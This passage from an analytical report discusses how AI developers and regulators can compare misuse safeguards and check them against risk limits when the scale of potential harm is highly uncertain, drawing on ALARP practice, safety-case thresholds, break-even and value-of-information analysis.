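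The test may change. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001. That November, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation made a recommendation about gross disproportion. Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expected the recommendation to have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) reports that the government accepted all the taskforce's recommendations. A new factor would change the figures in the table, but any test that weighs a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes would still require a rough estimate of K.

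### Limits on the remaining risk

A developer may also have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, OpenAI had recently said that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic had activated stricter safeguards. A developer can apply such capability thresholds without knowing K, but it cannot tell from them whether the safeguards it then adds are good enough.

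Clymer and colleagues translate the risk levels in a developer's policy into numbers. Their safety case must show that the expected harm the assistant adds stays below a threshold. Anterola and colleagues used such a threshold for cyberattacks, $1 billion a year.

Suppose the limit T is $50 million a year and, for simplicity, that attackers could do no harm without the assistant. A leaves 40% of K, so it meets the limit if K is below $125 million. B leaves 70%, so it meets the limit if K is below $71 million. With the same distribution for K, there is a 43% chance that both safeguards meet the limit, an 11% chance that only A does, and a 46% chance that neither does. Choosing A over B therefore affects whether the developer meets the limit in only 11% of cases.

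Whether A passes also depends on how the developer summarises its uncertainty. If the developer uses medians, A leaves $40 million of harm a year and passes, while B leaves $70 million and fails. But Clymer and colleagues define the limit in terms of expected harm, which requires the mean. With means, A leaves $284 million and B leaves $497 million, so both fail by a wide margin.

A developer could satisfy a limit without estimating K in two situations. One is when getting past the safeguards takes so long that the assistant no longer saves an attacker any time. The assistant then adds no harm, however many people try to misuse it. Clymer and colleagues think experts could sometimes recognise such a case from the red team's results alone, without a numerical model.

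A comparison can also be enough when the developer has an acceptable system to compare with. Clymer and colleagues describe the aim of safeguards as making a capable assistant about as risky as a less capable one without safeguards. If both assistants would attract the same number of attempts and a success would do the same damage with either, those factors cancel. But somebody must already have judged, in absolute terms, that the less capable assistant was safe enough.

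### Cautious inputs for limits and comparisons

Deliberately cautious inputs are safe for showing that a risk is below a limit, but they can distort a comparison. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) shows how severe the distortion can be with an example from nuclear safety, where British sites must meet both the ALARP test and numerical targets.

A plant has two independent safety barriers, and an accident happens only if both fail when needed. The best estimate is that each fails one time in 1,000, but a cautious analyst assumes one in 100. During maintenance, workers take one barrier out of service.

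| | Both barriers working | One barrier out of service | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 times |
| Best estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |

The cautious analyst overestimates the risk in both states but underestimates how much worse maintenance makes it. If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, it accounts for 12% of the yearly risk according to the cautious figures and 58% according to the best estimates. A manager who relied on the cautious figures could spend money on reducing the wrong risk.

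El-Shanawany concludes that analysts should replace cautious figures with best estimates and a description of their uncertainty. A developer that did this could use one set of estimates both to compare safeguards and to check risk against a limit, taking the high end of the range for the limit. Clymer and colleagues also warn against combining too many cautious assumptions, because overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden AI companies unnecessarily.

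### Why common random numbers do not help with a limit

Common random numbers, which expose every simulated option to the same chance events, can make a comparison much more precise. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this technique also helps to decide which options meet a limit. For each of 77 policies for restocking goods, the researchers wanted to know whether the chances of running out of stock during a year and of exceeding a set yearly cost were each below certain limits.

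The method needed an average of 806,178 simulated observations to sort the policies when each faced its own random customer demand, and 805,642 when all faced the same demand. The difference is less than 0.1% and well within the noise. In an easier version of the task, using the same demand for every policy (common random numbers) required slightly more observations.

Common random numbers help a comparison by giving the options' errors a positive covariance. A limit h is a fixed number with no variance and no covariance with anything, so

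Var(X − h) = Var(X)

A policy that happens to face unusually high demand looks worse than it is. Testing a second policy under the same demand makes the comparison between them fair, but the first policy still looks too bad when measured against the limit. The results of different policies were only weakly correlated in this experiment, but a stronger correlation would not have helped, because the method never subtracts one policy's result from another's.

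Drawing the same K for A and B shows that the safeguards tend to fail together, though it leaves A's remaining risk just as uncertain. If K is large enough for A's remaining risk to exceed the $50 million limit, B's exceeds it too, so the chance that both fail is 46%. An analyst who drew K separately for each safeguard would put that chance at 26%, and might wrongly conclude that at least one was likely to be good enough.

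### What it is worth to learn K

Paying for research to inform a decision is worthwhile only if the result could change that decision. If A and B cost the same and the developer has to adopt one of them, it should choose A whatever the value of K. Learning K would then be worth nothing for this choice, even if the estimate of K were uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

When the safeguards' costs differ, the developer can calculate the value of learning K. Suppose again that A costs $20 million and B costs $5 million. The developer would choose A based on expected net benefit. If it then learned that K was only $10 million, A would prevent just $6 million of harm, so dropping A would save a net $14 million. If K turned out to be $30 million, the developer would switch to B and gain $6 million. If K were above $50 million, it would keep A and gain nothing. Weighting each possible gain by its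 probability gives an average of about $3.8 million a year.

If A cost $105 million instead, the average gain would be about $55 million a year, because the developer would be much more likely to have made an expensive mistake. These are upper limits, since real research would leave some uncertainty about K. The developer would gain just as much from learning only whether K is below $16.7 million, above $333 million or in between, because it would make the same choices as if it knew K exactly.

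A developer deciding which safeguard to build first should therefore spend its research money on red-team tests of both. A regulator deciding how much protection to demand needs evidence about how many people attempt attacks and how much damage those attacks do. HSE expects its inspectors to press for stronger controls when such evidence shows that a hazard is significantly more dangerous than people thought, and to accept weaker ones when it shows that the hazard is less dangerous. The same evidence would be useful to every AI developer, so governments have a reason to help pay for it.

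### Break-even analysis

If better evidence about K is not available, the developer can use a *break-even analysis* to calculate how large K would have to be to change its choice. A is worth its extra cost over B if K is above $50 million a year, which is equivalent to one successful attack every 20 years that does $1 billion of damage. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, that rate corresponds to five attempts a year. People who could not put a number on K may still be able to say whether they expect more than five attempts a year.

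HSE recommends a related method, sensitivity analysis, in which an employer varies the inputs of a cost-benefit analysis to see how the result changes. It considers this particularly important when an employer wants to show that a further measure is not reasonably practicable. It also acknowledges that employers often know little about how often an accident would happen or how many people it would kill.

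A break-even figure is most useful when it is far from any plausible estimate. Righetti, for example, estimates that AI coaching for novices would add 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics. If the developer values preventing a death at $10 million, and A and B also remove 60% and 30% of this risk, the break-even point of $50 million equals five deaths a year. Even if Righetti's estimate were a hundred times too high, choosing A over B would be justified if the developer's assistant accounted for only about 4% of the true increase.

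Simulations by Kim and colleagues show that a quantity is much easier to judge against a limit when it is far from that limit. For an event with a true probability of 15%, their method needed an average of about 1,130 observations to reach a decision when the limit was also 15%. It needed about 210 when the limit was 6.9% and about 125 when the limit was 1.5%.

In the original example, break-even analysis doesn't settle the decision because K could be on either side of the break-even point. K's median is $100 million, twice the break-even point of $50 million, but there is a 36% chance that K is below $50 million. Break-even analysis also can't resolve the dispute about rare disasters. If A costs $105 million, the break-even point is $333 million, which is above K's median but below its mean. A developer will therefore choose B if it compares this figure with a typical year, but A if it uses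 the long-run average.

### When every option is inadequate

A clear ranking can make a bad situation look acceptable. Suppose K is $10 billion a year, the limit is $1 billion, and A leaves $4 billion of expected harm while B leaves $7 billion. A developer could truthfully say that it tested both safeguards and chose the one that removes twice as much risk, but the expected harm from its assistant would still be four times the limit. HSE warns its inspectors against a similar confusion when it treats deciding whether something is safe enough as separate from improving standards.

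When no option meets the limits, a decision-maker may also be tempted to relax them. Kim and colleagues designed their method to let a manager do this and try again, which is sensible for a shop that would rather accept a higher chance of running out of stock than close. But a developer that raised its limit on catastrophic harm until one of its safeguards passed would learn nothing about whether the assistant was safe.

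Even so, A prevents $3 billion more harm a year than B, so a developer that is going to use one of them should use A. It would be a mistake to assume A is good enough because it ranks first, or to leave better options out of the comparison. One such option is not releasing the assistant, which prevents all the harm it would add, so no safeguard can prevent more. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer may restrict access if the estimated risk stays too high. Deciding whether restricting access is worth losing the assistant's benefits again requires an estimate of K.

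Absolute estimates can also give false comfort, as when the developer in the earlier example reports that A leaves a median of $40 million and omits the mean of $284 million. A more informative way to present a ranking is to state the share of risk that each safeguard leaves. To meet a limit T, a safeguard must remove at least

1 − T/K

of the risk. If everyone agrees that K is at least ten times the limit, though they disagree about how much more, an adequate safeguard has to remove at least 90%. A removes 60%, so it fails whoever is right about K.
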